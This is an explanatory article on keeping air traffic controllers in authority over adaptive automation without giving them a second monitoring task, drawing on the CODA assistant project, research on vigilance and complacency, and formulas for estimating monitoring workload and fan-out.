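# Keeping human authority over adaptive automation without adding a second monitoring task

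## The controller, the assistant and the cost of staying in charge

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between a person and a machine while the work is going on, and it starts each change itself. An ordinary autopilot flies until the pilot switches it off. An adaptive system measures something, such as the amount of traffic or signs of fatigue, and takes on more of the work or hands some back when the measurement crosses a limit. That measured condition is called the trigger. In adaptable automation, the person starts each change. In a hybrid system, either the person or the machine can start one.

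The operator is the person who does the primary work and holds authority over the machine. Adaptive automation should help the operator in busy periods and keep them in practice during quiet ones. But the operator usually stays responsible for the result, and so has to watch automation whose share of the job keeps changing. The problem is clear in air traffic control, because watching takes attention and a controller on a busy shift has very little to spare.

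### A minute of the controller's work

En-route controllers, also called area controllers, look after flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. Control centres divide their airspace into sectors, and two people normally work each one. The executive controller gives pilots their instructions. The planner works out solutions ahead of time and phones neighbouring sectors.

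SKYbrary's *The Area Controller*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, describes the controller's routine as a loop of scanning, planning and executing. The controller looks at each aircraft for a second or two, searching for pairs that will come too close and for aircraft that have strayed from their instructions. One scan follows another for an hour or two, until the next break, with radio and phone calls constantly interrupting. There is no strict rule for how often to look at each aircraft, but controllers try to leave none unattended for more than a minute. With twenty aircraft in the sector, one pass takes 20 to 40 seconds, provided nothing needs a longer look.

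When the scan finds a conflict, the controller needs a plan. Suppose aircraft A asks to climb through the level of aircraft B, and their tracks will later diverge. The controller clears A to a level 1,000 feet below B, waits until the two are safely apart, and then clears A the rest of the way. The US National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gives the fixed minimum separation for American en-route traffic in the 1990s as five miles horizontally or, depending on altitude, 1,000 or 2,000 feet vertically. Keeping aircraft apart is the controller's primary task.

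Between the two instructions to aircraft A, the controller has to remember an unfinished intention, along with several others. These are part of a mental model that controllers call "the picture". For *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce* (2025), Hall, Grigg and colleagues spent about 60 hours watching operations at centres in Seattle, Oakland and Miami, and they modelled 368 tasks for the two controllers of a sector. Even a small task, such as accepting an aircraft from the next sector, requires a controller to consider the current workload, the weather, any traffic restrictions in force and whether the aircraft's flight plan is valid. Controllers also leave themselves reminders, such as a ring drawn on the display around an aircraft that may come close to another.

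### What an assistant could take over

Some of this work is routine, such as assigning a flight a new transponder code (the number that identifies it to radar), giving an arriving aircraft its standard arrival route, passing ordinary weather information to a pilot, and getting the next sector to agree to a transfer. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the tasks an assistant could support.

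Their paper comes from CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), a European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026 with funding from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research. *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, explains the purpose with an example. A controller is handling complex traffic at a medium workload, and the system predicts that incoming tasks will push the workload past what one person can manage. Before that happens, the system raises the level of automation, switches on more tools or requests that the sector be split between more controllers.

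CODA was the layer that decides when to help. Bonelli (2025) points out in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* that the AI tools such a layer would activate were outside the project. When the CODA assistant takes over a task, the task only moves to the assistant's side of a prototype screen, with a notice, a reason and a way for the controller to take it back. The assistant is not allowed to issue instructions that keep aircraft apart, and the controller remains responsible for detecting and resolving conflicts.

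### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have long described such arrangements by how much the computer decides on its own. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978. The scale below paraphrases a version Sheridan published in 1987, as printed by the National Research Council.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
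| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

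The important step for human authority is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5, called management by consent, the automation acts only if the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects within a set time, known as the veto window.

Moving up the scale does not end the monitoring either. The Council notes that at level 7 the operator can no longer influence the action but may still follow what the automation does, because a change in its state can affect other parts of the system.

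A single number per system hides how much the level of automation can vary between parts of a task. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) argued that the ten levels best describe the choice of an action, and it used separate scales for gathering information and carrying out the action. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens settled on four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Radar processing that fixes an aircraft's position automates the acquiring of information, while a tool that projects two flight paths forward and warns of a conflict automates analysis. Software that recommends a new flight level automates part of deciding, and software that sends the instruction to the cockpit automates part of acting. Control centres already use a lot of automation in the first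 two stages, including the conflict-detection tools and deviation alerts that SKYbrary describes. An assistant that takes over tasks also does some of the deciding and acting, where it is harder to establish who is in charge.

CODA has three modes, each with what Veyrié and colleagues call an authority contract, which sets out what the assistant may do and what the controller must or may do in return. In Manual mode, the assistant monitors and informs, and the controller keeps every task. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval, which corresponds to level 5. In Proactive-Strong, roughly level 6, it starts the takeover itself, notifies the controller at once and allows a short time for a veto. The mode depends on traffic, pending tasks and, when it can be estimated reliably enough, the controller's mental state. The designers chose three modes because they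 expected more to confuse controllers about which one was active, and a simple on-off switch could not separate a recommendation from an action.

Controllers later used a simpler prototype in simulation. Bonelli reports that technical constraints led the team to hand over whole flights instead of single tasks, with one setting that required approval and another that assigned flights automatically and let the controller take them back.

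### What authority consists of, and what it costs

An operator with authority over an assistant can see what it is doing and is about to do, approve or refuse what it proposes, stop an announced action before it begins, and take back a task it already has. The operator can stop an action only until the commit point. After that, the operator can take back the task and correct the result, but cannot cancel the action.

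Operators may have the authority to override automation but find it hard to use in practice. The National Research Council gives an example from the cockpit. The Airbus A320 has a protection system that keeps the aircraft within safe flying limits, and pilots can override it only by turning off certain flight control computers. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 have "soft" limits that the crew can override. Both designs let the crew exceed the limits, but few pilots would want to shut down computers in an emergency.

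Using authority also takes effort, even when the controls are good. In the transponder example, a controller without an assistant notices that the flight needs a new code, gives the instruction, listens for the acknowledgement and updates the record. If the assistant handles the change and the controller checks that it picked the right flight, that the code is correct and that the pilot acknowledged it, the controller repeats most of the thinking and is spared little more than the talking. Checking nothing would save more effort, but the veto would no longer guard against mistakes, because the window would close unused whether the action was right or wrong.

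A useful arrangement therefore has the operator exercise authority over some actions but not all, since authority that is never exercised is nominal and exercising it over every action saves no work. The operator needs to look often enough, and at the right things, to catch the errors that matter, while using less attention than the tasks themselves would take.

When the assistant's changes appear on an aircraft's own label, a controller can notice them while scanning the traffic and hardly leave the primary task. If the controller has to turn to a second screen and read down a list, checking the assistant becomes a parallel monitoring task, a separate job that competes with the primary task for attention. It takes time from the same minute in which the controller has to look at every aircraft in the sector. Adaptive automation makes the timing worse, because a system that steps in when traffic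 builds up also creates its checking work then.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with process plants and included some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" for a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove the operator from the system, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, often with little thought for how a person is to do them.

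Bainbridge's analysis focuses on the two jobs that remain for people after automation: monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Retellings often begin elsewhere. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), for instance, puts first a remark from Bainbridge's introduction, that a more advanced control system makes the human contribution more crucial.

Taking over from automation is hard because operators lack both recent practice and current knowledge of the process. Manual skill fades with disuse, and operators probably step in when something has already gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Researchers now use the term "situation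 awareness" for knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. An operator is "out of the loop" when they have lost this awareness and no longer follow the process closely enough to notice a fault or take over well.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways worse, though it looks easier. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The more serious irony, Bainbridge wrote, is that the plant installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. Bainbridge concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task" because, if the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator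 can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Not all of this applies to a controller with an adaptive assistant. The controller is still working traffic, so the half-hour limit on staring at a quiet display matters less than in an automated plant. A transponder code is also simple enough for a person to check. Two other points in the paper seem more relevant. One is that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. The other is that operators notice odd behaviour in the things they look at as part of their own control work and may miss it elsewhere. A routine exchange with an aircraft is therefore also a chance to notice something about it, and the controller may lose that chance if an assistant takes over the exchange.

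The other is an experiment that Ephrath reported in 1980 and Bainbridge cites. Performance was worse with the computer's help than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer, in effect a parallel monitoring task, added to their workload.

### What the controllers in CODA's workshops wanted

The CODA team showed its design to controllers while still developing it. Veyrié and colleagues held three workshops at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, between November 2023 and October 2024. Thirteen people from outside the research team took part. Eight were en-route controllers who worked as instructors at the school, each with more than 15 years' experience. Three were student controllers, and two were engineering students specialising in data visualisation.

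In the first workshop, which lasted three hours, the researchers asked four of the instructors and the student controllers which routine activities they might want help with, and when help would be unsafe or disruptive. Two other instructors and the engineering students reviewed an early prototype in the second workshop, and the last two instructors reviewed the final design in the third. The researchers took structured notes, grouped the comments into themes and turned these into design requirements.

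This led to the requirement that controllers should keep their authority without acquiring a parallel monitoring task. That is the researchers' summary, but the participants' remarks support it. "You don't want to lose time by checking," one said in the third workshop, and participants in the second had already made acceptance conditional on not having to verify the system constantly. The third workshop also produced the complaint that "you cannot see what CODA is doing". Wanting less to check conflicts with wanting to see more of what the system is doing. The researchers therefore proposed selective information, which a controller can take in quickly when a task changes hands and otherwise ignore.

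This evidence is modest. The instructors all came from one school, they may have been more open to automation than most of their colleagues, and many of the most specific demands came from the two who attended the final session. The workshops did not measure workload, but they do show that experienced controllers' acceptance of the assistant depended on how much checking it required. Their worry was reasonable. When four controllers later worked with the prototype in simulation, their mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to the learning curve and partly to the need to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing.

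## Estimating how much monitoring a delegated task creates

The CODA team had to build a prototype to learn that handing flights over to the automation left its controllers' workload about the same. A designer can make a rough estimate much earlier by counting the things the operator will have to check, guessing how long each check lasts and how often it recurs, and adding up the total time. The guesses will be off, but they can still show that a proposed assistant would need more attention than the operator has.

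### Why checking costs attention

Research on vigilance, the sustained watch for rare signals, suggests that such a budget should count monitoring as work, even though someone who is only watching seems to be doing nothing. Grier and colleagues (2003) note that vigilance tasks impose a substantial mental workload and can be highly stressful. They attribute missed signals to a decline in the person's capacity to process information as they watch, rather than to a loss of alertness.

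Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines during a watch. Helton and Russell (2015) describe an overload account, in which the watch depletes specific mental resources, and an underload account, in which monotony causes the decline. The difference matters in a quiet control room because overload would be a reason to give the operator less to watch, while underload would be a reason to give them more to do.

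Busy operators have a different problem, called complacency. They check the automation less well than they should because it usually works and they have other tasks to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those with alternating reliability.

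When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. But they monitored badly when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A controller would likewise have to check an assistant while doing other work.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people act on a decision aid's wrong advice or miss something because the aid did not flag it.

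A designer should therefore estimate separately how much checking safety requires and how much operators will actually do on a busy shift. If operators don't have time for all the required checking, they will do less than that, and telling them to be careful will not make up the difference.

### Controllers as monitors

In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers' monitoring under Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own headings, altitudes and speeds and keep a safe distance from other aircraft while controllers mostly watched. Controllers in the simulation worked in two roles. They looked for potential conflicts and resolved them by giving clearances when they were active controllers, but only clicked a button when they noticed a conflict as passive monitors.

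*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a wiki entry, summarises the paper's experiment. Every controller worked in both roles, with an average of 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. The experimenters used the same traffic for both roles but rotated the sector and changed the call signs, so that any difference would come from the role and not from the geometry of the conflicts. The entry lists 14 controllers, but the paper's abstract lists 18.

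On average, the controllers flagged potential conflicts 251 seconds ahead when they were in control and 197 seconds ahead when they were monitoring. The gap came from heavy traffic, where they flagged conflicts almost two minutes later when monitoring, with no such delay in moderate traffic. They missed about 15% of conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic, and these rates did not differ significantly between the roles.

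The monitors had no conflicts to resolve, yet their workload did not differ significantly from that of the active controllers on either a questionnaire or objective measures. Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that active controllers found monitoring easier but used the effort they saved to resolve conflicts. If so, removing the active part of the job freed no attention, because monitoring absorbed it.

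The result warrants caution, partly because workload may have been high in every condition, which would hide a difference between the roles. The controllers were also new to airspace without fixed routes and might have improved with practice. They were monitoring pilots' decisions, so applying the result to a machine assistant assumes that people monitor machines in much the same way. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended leaving authority for separation with the controller, as CODA later did.

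### Counting looks

For visual checks, the basic calculation is short. An item's share of the operator's visual attention is the length of one look divided by the time from the start of that look to the start of the next. The total is the sum over all the items:

total share = (look₁ ÷ interval₁) + (look₂ ÷ interval₂) + …

If an assistant is handling ten flights and the operator looks at each for 1.5 seconds every 30 seconds, each flight takes 5% (1.5 ÷ 30) of the operator's visual attention, and the ten together take half.

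This way of estimating monitoring goes back to work on instrument panels for NASA. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) treated attention as a single channel that deals with one source at a time. After each look, the observer grows less certain about that source, partly because it changes and partly because the observer forgets. Once the uncertainty passes some level, the observer has to look again.

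They also worked out how long and how frequent the looks have to be. If a pointer swings at up to W cycles per second, an observer who wants to follow its whole movement needs at least 2W looks per second, by a standard result in information theory. The share of time that the instrument takes is then:

share = 2W × (K × log₂(A ÷ E) + C)

Here A is the typical size of the pointer's movement and E is the reading error the observer can accept. K is the time needed to absorb one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and holding them still. If the observer can accept twice the error, each look is only K seconds shorter. If the source changes half as fast, its whole share of the observer's time halves. Looking more often than necessary wastes time, because every look takes at least C even when there is almost nothing new to see.

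An operator checking an assistant usually needs to know only whether a value is still within its limits, which Senders and colleagues call check-reading. How long the operator can safely wait between looks then depends on the last reading. To illustrate their equations for this case, suppose a value drifts around its average, and the correlation between readings decays with a time constant of 60 seconds. The limit is 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the operator accepts roughly a 2% chance that the value will be over the limit at the next look. The operator can wait 31 seconds after a reading at the average, but only 6.5 seconds after a reading halfway to the limit.

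A monitoring estimate based on one average interval between looks will be too low when conditions are bad. Ten flights in tightening traffic could need several times as many looks as the same ten flights with plenty of room around them.

The budget also has to include the controller's normal scan. SKYbrary's figures are one or two seconds per aircraft and at least one look a minute, so a sector of twenty aircraft already takes about half of the controller's visual attention. If the assistant is handling ten of those flights, the controller still has to scan them because he or she is still responsible for finding conflicts. The table shows how much different ways of checking would add, again with illustrative numbers.

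| How the controller checks the ten flights | Added share | Total with the normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| A separate 1.5-second look at each, every 30 seconds | 50% | 100% |
| A separate 1.5-second look at each, every 60 seconds | 25% | 75% |
| An extra half-second during the normal scan, every 60 seconds | 8% | 58% |

The 100% row is impossible in practice because it leaves no time to look at anything else. Even 75% may be too much. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That threshold covers all work, including thinking and acting, so the time budgeted for looking alone should stay well below it.

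The sum gives the attention that adequate checking needs, but it doesn't predict what people will do. In the *Supervisory sampling and control* experiment, people chose when to sample a changing signal and were penalized for each sample and each prediction error. They departed from the best possible strategy in several consistent ways. Senders and colleagues found good overall support for their simple theory of how often and how long people look, but noted that it gives only the average interval between looks, not how widely the intervals vary. An operator could average 30 seconds between checks and still leave one flight unchecked for two minutes.

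### How many things one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have approached the same problem from the other end, by asking how many robots one person can run at once. They call this number the fan-out. It depends on the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to spend with one robot, and on the neglect time, which is how long the robot can then do without them before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, first work out the fraction of the person's time that one robot takes:

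attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is one divided by that fraction:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time

Fan-out is the reciprocal of the attention demand used in the sampling sum. A flight that needs 1.5 seconds of attention and can then wait 28.5 seconds has an attention demand of 5% and a fan-out of 20, so ten such flights use half the operator's capacity.

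Neglect time and interaction time are both harder to estimate than they look. A designer can raise neglect time just by slowing the robot down, which may not help with the job. A smarter robot may need instructions so elaborate that the extra interaction time cancels out the gain. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that operators step in sooner when they do not trust a robot.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) encountered the trust problem when they tried to measure neglect time in simulations. They put a robot at a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the times real users left the robots alone. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early, and they set short, safe goals because they doubted that the robots could sort out small problems. Sometimes they watched a robot that was working well,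 so in Olsen and Wood's terms the robot was active but not neglected.

They therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They redefined fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time. An assistant's designer could make the same initial mistake by assuming that an operator will leave the software alone for as long as it can run safely.

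Olsen and Wood also split interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots to choose which one to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Giving the command took little of the time when there were several robots, so a faster button or menu would not save much. They expected checking to take longer as the number of robots grew. If so, the formula with a fixed interaction time will overestimate how many robots a person can handle.

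### Adding the waiting time

The basic formula also assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell dropped that assumption. A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. They added both delays to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

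With a neglect time of 90 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, the formula gives ten vehicles if none of them wait, and 4.6 if each waits an average of 15 seconds.

To measure real waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Participants trained for 90 minutes to two hours, then completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the decision support. The first was a table of times and targets, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself when the rules of engagement allowed, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

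People not noticing a problem accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting in a queue. Including the waiting time lowered the predicted capacity for the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The drop was 36% even in the version with the veto, where the computer did the arming and firing.

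An adaptive assistant's advice can become another task to manage, even when it is meant to reduce workload. This happened with the version that gave warnings and suggestions. When its users had no other task, they fixated on clearing the predicted busy periods and lost track of what the drones were doing. In the harder session, their drones spent significantly more time in queues than drones under the veto version.

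With only three people per version, the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also present the formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, not a forecast. It assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent. Aircraft in a sector are neither, and a new level for one can put it in conflict with another that the controller may still be handling. Crandall (2009) argues that neglect time and interaction time are informative about unmanned vehicles but insufficient on their own. For a controller's assistant, the formula is most useful for ruling out designs.

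### Whether handing over a task saves time

Looks and fan-out measure what supervision costs. To decide whether delegation is worth it, a designer has to compare that cost with the work it removes. For a single task, the comparison is:

gain = manual time − (handover time + checking time + probability of correction × recovery time)

Manual time is the time the operator would spend doing the task. Handover time covers reading the assistant's notice and approving it or letting it pass. Recovery time is the time needed to correct the assistant's mistake when it makes one.

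The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose a routine task takes 12 seconds by hand, while handing it over takes 3 seconds and checking it takes 4. One delegation in twenty needs correcting, and each correction takes 40 seconds, which adds an average of 2 seconds per task. The operator then spends an average of 9 seconds per task instead of 12.

| Case | Handover | Checking | Average correction | Gain |
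|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 3 s | 4 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| Checking takes twice as long | 3 s | 8 s | 2 s | −1 s |
| Errors are three times as common | 3 s | 4 s | 6 s | −1 s |
| Checking takes one second | 3 s | 1 s | 2 s | 6 s |

If checking doubles to 8 seconds, delegation adds a second to the operator's work each time. Delegation breaks even at 7 seconds of checking. If checking stays at 4 seconds, the gain disappears only when the assistant needs correcting in one case out of eight. In this example, a few extra seconds of checking reduce the benefit as much as a tripled error rate, so a designer who works only on accuracy could miss the larger problem.

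The gain is small even when delegation goes well. If each delegated task saves 3 seconds, thirty tasks an hour would free a minute and a half. Savings of that size would be hard to detect in a small trial, and CODA's simulation had only four controllers.

If the operator does not check at all, handover still takes 3 seconds, so the gain is 9 seconds minus the average time per case spent fixing errors that nobody caught in time. If errors still occur in one case out of twenty, skipping the check beats the original arrangement as long as an uncaught error takes less than 120 seconds to fix. That may well be true for some routine tasks, where checking every case would waste attention, but skipping the check would be absurd for a clearance that keeps two aircraft apart.

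A designer can get reasonable figures without a working assistant. Recordings of current operations give the manual times. For checking times, the designer can time people as they check made-up examples on a mock-up of the screen. These people should preferably have other work to do, given the monitoring results of the 1993 complacency experiment. Running the decision software on recorded traffic gives a first error rate. The figures should come from the kind of sector where the assistant will work, because workload and the quality of monitoring are likely to differ between sectors and types of controller, as the National Research Council warns. They remain estimates until someone measures the load in the finished system.

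### What the sum leaves out

Switching between tasks takes time. When a controller turns from a developing conflict to a notice from the assistant, they have to work out what the notice is about, and afterwards pick up the conflict where they left it. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this switching time separately because their software recorded when someone started working on a drone, but not when that person had understood the situation. If the handover and the check each add even 2 seconds of reorientation, the starting example goes from a gain of 3 seconds to a loss of 1.

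Averages also don't show when demands bunch together. Senders and colleagues proposed using queueing theory to model this, because an information source has to wait while the observer is busy with another. If checks come up at random and each takes 1.5 seconds, the standard formula gives an average wait of 0.75 seconds when checks fill half of the operator's time, and 6.75 seconds when they fill 90%. A correction can delay checks much more. If the operator spends 40 seconds correcting one flight, all ten flights that needed a check every 30 seconds are overdue by the end, and catching up takes another 15 seconds.

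Adaptive automation steps in when traffic builds up, so handover and checking take up the operator's time in busy minutes, while the time saved on a task done later may come in a quiet one. If the assistant predicts the peak early enough, the operator can deal with the handovers beforehand, and then even a delegation with no net saving moves work out of the busiest minutes. A designer should therefore calculate the net saving for the busiest five or ten minutes as well as for the whole shift.

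The sum also leaves out the operator's gradual loss of the ability to take over, and it handles rare, severe errors badly. If the assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 delegations, a recovery time of an hour adds less than a twentieth of a second to the average, and some mistakes leave no time for recovery. Seconds of attention are the wrong unit for such errors, so the designer has to assess them separately, whatever the calculated gain. Checking is also a weak defence against them. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people were worst at catching the automation's failures when its reliability never varied, and an assistant that goes wrong once in 100,000 times will look perfectly steady to anyone working with it.

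## Choosing which tasks the assistant may take

The surest way to prevent rare, dangerous errors is to keep the assistant off tasks in which it could make them. The easiest way to limit monitoring is then to assign it only those remaining tasks that need little of it. A task that the operator can safely leave alone for several minutes takes very little effort to supervise, even on a poor display.

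A task needs little monitoring if it is fairly independent of the operator's other work and if mistakes in it become obvious without checking, do no harm for a while and are easy to correct. If the assistant is late in reminding a controller about a routine transfer, for example, the next sector will probably phone. But if it clears an aircraft to climb through an occupied level, the controller may have only a minute or two to notice.

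### CODA's five conditions

CODA's designers divided a controller's work into preventing collisions, which the assistant may never take over, and keeping the traffic orderly, where it may take over some tasks. Veyrié and colleagues set five conditions for these tasks, and a task has to meet all of them:

1. It does not create, change or replace a clearance that is safety-critical or keeps aircraft apart.
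2. It has no direct and immediate effect on the separation between aircraft.
3. Its duration and its consequences are limited.
4. The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
5. Nothing in the local traffic, the coordination with other sectors or the radio communication makes it unclear whether the assistant should have it.

Their main example is a change of speed. Suppose an aircraft could slow down by 20 knots. In one situation, the next sector is busy, and its controllers could handle the aircraft more easily if it arrived a minute later. No other traffic is near, so the instruction isn't needed to keep aircraft apart. The controller can cancel it by restoring the old speed, and a delay in sending it would only make traffic flow a little less smoothly. The instruction meets the conditions as long as nothing unusual is happening around the flight.

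In another situation, the aircraft is catching up with a slower one at the same level, and the lower speed will keep them five miles apart. The pilot hears the same words, but the instruction is now a separation clearance. It immediately affects the distance between the two aircraft, and cancelling it would bring the conflict back, so it has to stay with the controller.

The two situations also differ in how much supervision they need. The controller probably needs to look only once at the aircraft that is slowing down to smooth the flow. For the aircraft that is catching up, the controller would have to check that the assistant had sent the instruction and then watch the gap as closely as if they had given it themselves, so delegating would save at most a few seconds of talking.

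Even when a speed change just smooths the flow of aircraft, CODA may only recommend it or mark it as suitable for assistance. Veyrié and colleagues leave speed changes that manage a queue to the controller, but the two cases are hard to separate because a queue of aircraft is not very different from a flow.

### Why a fixed list of safe tasks fails

The speed example shows that a task's name is not enough to determine whether it is safe to delegate, although a list of permitted tasks would be easier to program and to learn. The same is true of more routine work. The table paraphrases some of the boundaries that Veyrié and colleagues drew.

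| Task | What the assistant may do | When the task stays with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Change a transponder code | Remind the controller, prepare the change or take over the task | The situation is abnormal and needs immediate judgement |
| Assign a standard arrival route | Recommend the usual route | The route is part of resolving a conflict, or the arrival sequence is unsettled |
| Give routine information | Notify the controller, prepare a reminder or show which flight is affected | The information is safety-critical or ambiguous |
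| Prepare a transfer to the next sector | Track the transfer, remind the controller or prepare it for confirmation | The sectors are still negotiating, or the conditions are unusual |

Controllers had the same difficulty in the third CODA workshop, when they sorted the project's tasks into critical, not critical and unsure. Whether they considered holding, in which aircraft circle while they wait, to be critical depended on how many aircraft were involved.

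Software can get some of this context from traffic data. CODA, for example, can leave other tasks alone when there is a conflict alert. A flight in a detected or suspected conflict stays entirely with the controller.

The controller's intentions are harder to detect. A controller may be delaying an instruction on purpose to keep several landing sequences possible, or waiting for a pilot to read back an earlier one. They may also expect two aircraft to come close before any alert appears. The software can't distinguish a deliberate delay from an overdue task. Veyrié and colleagues let the controller refuse the takeover, reclaim the task or keep the flight in Manual mode. Each of these takes attention, so a badly timed takeover adds to the controller's work even when it does no harm. Designers can reduce this extra work by starting with tasks whose timing matters little.

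The conditions do not specify how long a task may last or how much nearby traffic makes a handover unclear, and Veyrié and colleagues call for more precise criteria that others can test. They also cover safety and control but not the time that checking takes. In the previous section's worked example, a 12-second task became a net loss of time when each check took 8 seconds. A task like that could meet all five conditions and still not be worth delegating, so a designer also needs to calculate the time involved.

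### Dividing the work by function

CODA's conditions apply to one task at a time, but a designer also has to decide how to divide the work as a whole. One way is by function, where the assistant does the same step for every aircraft, such as looking for conflicts or sending instructions. The amount of monitoring may then depend on whether the assistant helps to acquire information, analyse it, decide or act.

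Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, compared these four stages in an experiment for NASA. Forty students, in five groups of eight, played a simplified radar game in which aircraft flew towards an airport at the centre of the screen. They had to clear each aircraft to land before it arrived or collided with another. They could see only a small part of the radar picture at a time, through a movable window. Clicking on an aircraft opened a radio link, which took about 7 seconds, and a second click started a clearance, which took about 23 seconds more.

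One group worked without help throughout. Each of the others received adaptive help with one stage:

- **Acquiring information:** the computer moved the window across the radar picture and could lock it onto an aircraft.
- **Analysing information:** a table listed every aircraft with details such as its speed, its distance from the airport and whether it might collide.
- **Deciding:** a table ranked the aircraft by how urgently they needed a clearance.
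- **Acting:** the computer issued the clearance automatically once the participant had opened the radio link.

The participants also had to keep a moving pointer within range on a separate gauge. The help came on when a participant's score on this second task fell one standard deviation below that person's average in training, and went off when the score rose one standard deviation above it. Everyone completed two 20-minute trials. In the groups with help, it was on for an average of 26% of the time.

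Help with acting gave the best results. While it was on, participants cleared a larger share of the aircraft than those with other kinds of help, although the difference was only marginally significant. In the second trial, they also did significantly better during the minutes they worked manually than the group that never had help.

While the help was on, gauge scores were significantly better when it supported acquiring information or acting than when it supported analysis. People with the analysis table scored worse on the gauge when the table was on than when it was off. Kaber and colleagues suggest that the table held their attention as they tried to work out the best order for the aircraft. The trigger was designed on the assumption that help would free attention, so once the table came on, its users were unlikely to reach the gauge score that would switch it off.

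Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to adaptive help with acquiring information and acting than with analysing and deciding. The evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, especially for deciding. Help with deciding did no worse than help with acquiring information in the time spent under automation or the number of switches. The overall workload ratings did not differ significantly either. To balance the workload, the experimenters also showed six aircraft at a time to the groups with help in analysing and deciding, but five to the groups with help in acquiring information and acting. Differences between these groups could therefore reflect the amount of traffic as well as the kind of help. The difference in traffic cannot explain the drop in gauge scores within the analysis group.

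The form of the help may also have mattered more than the stage. In the two conditions with the better gauge scores, the computer took over searching or clicking, while the analysis aid gave people more to read. When the computer issued a clearance, it carried out a choice the participant had already made, so there was little to check. For a controller, the nearest equivalent would be software that sends an instruction the controller has just decided on.

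### Dividing the work by flight

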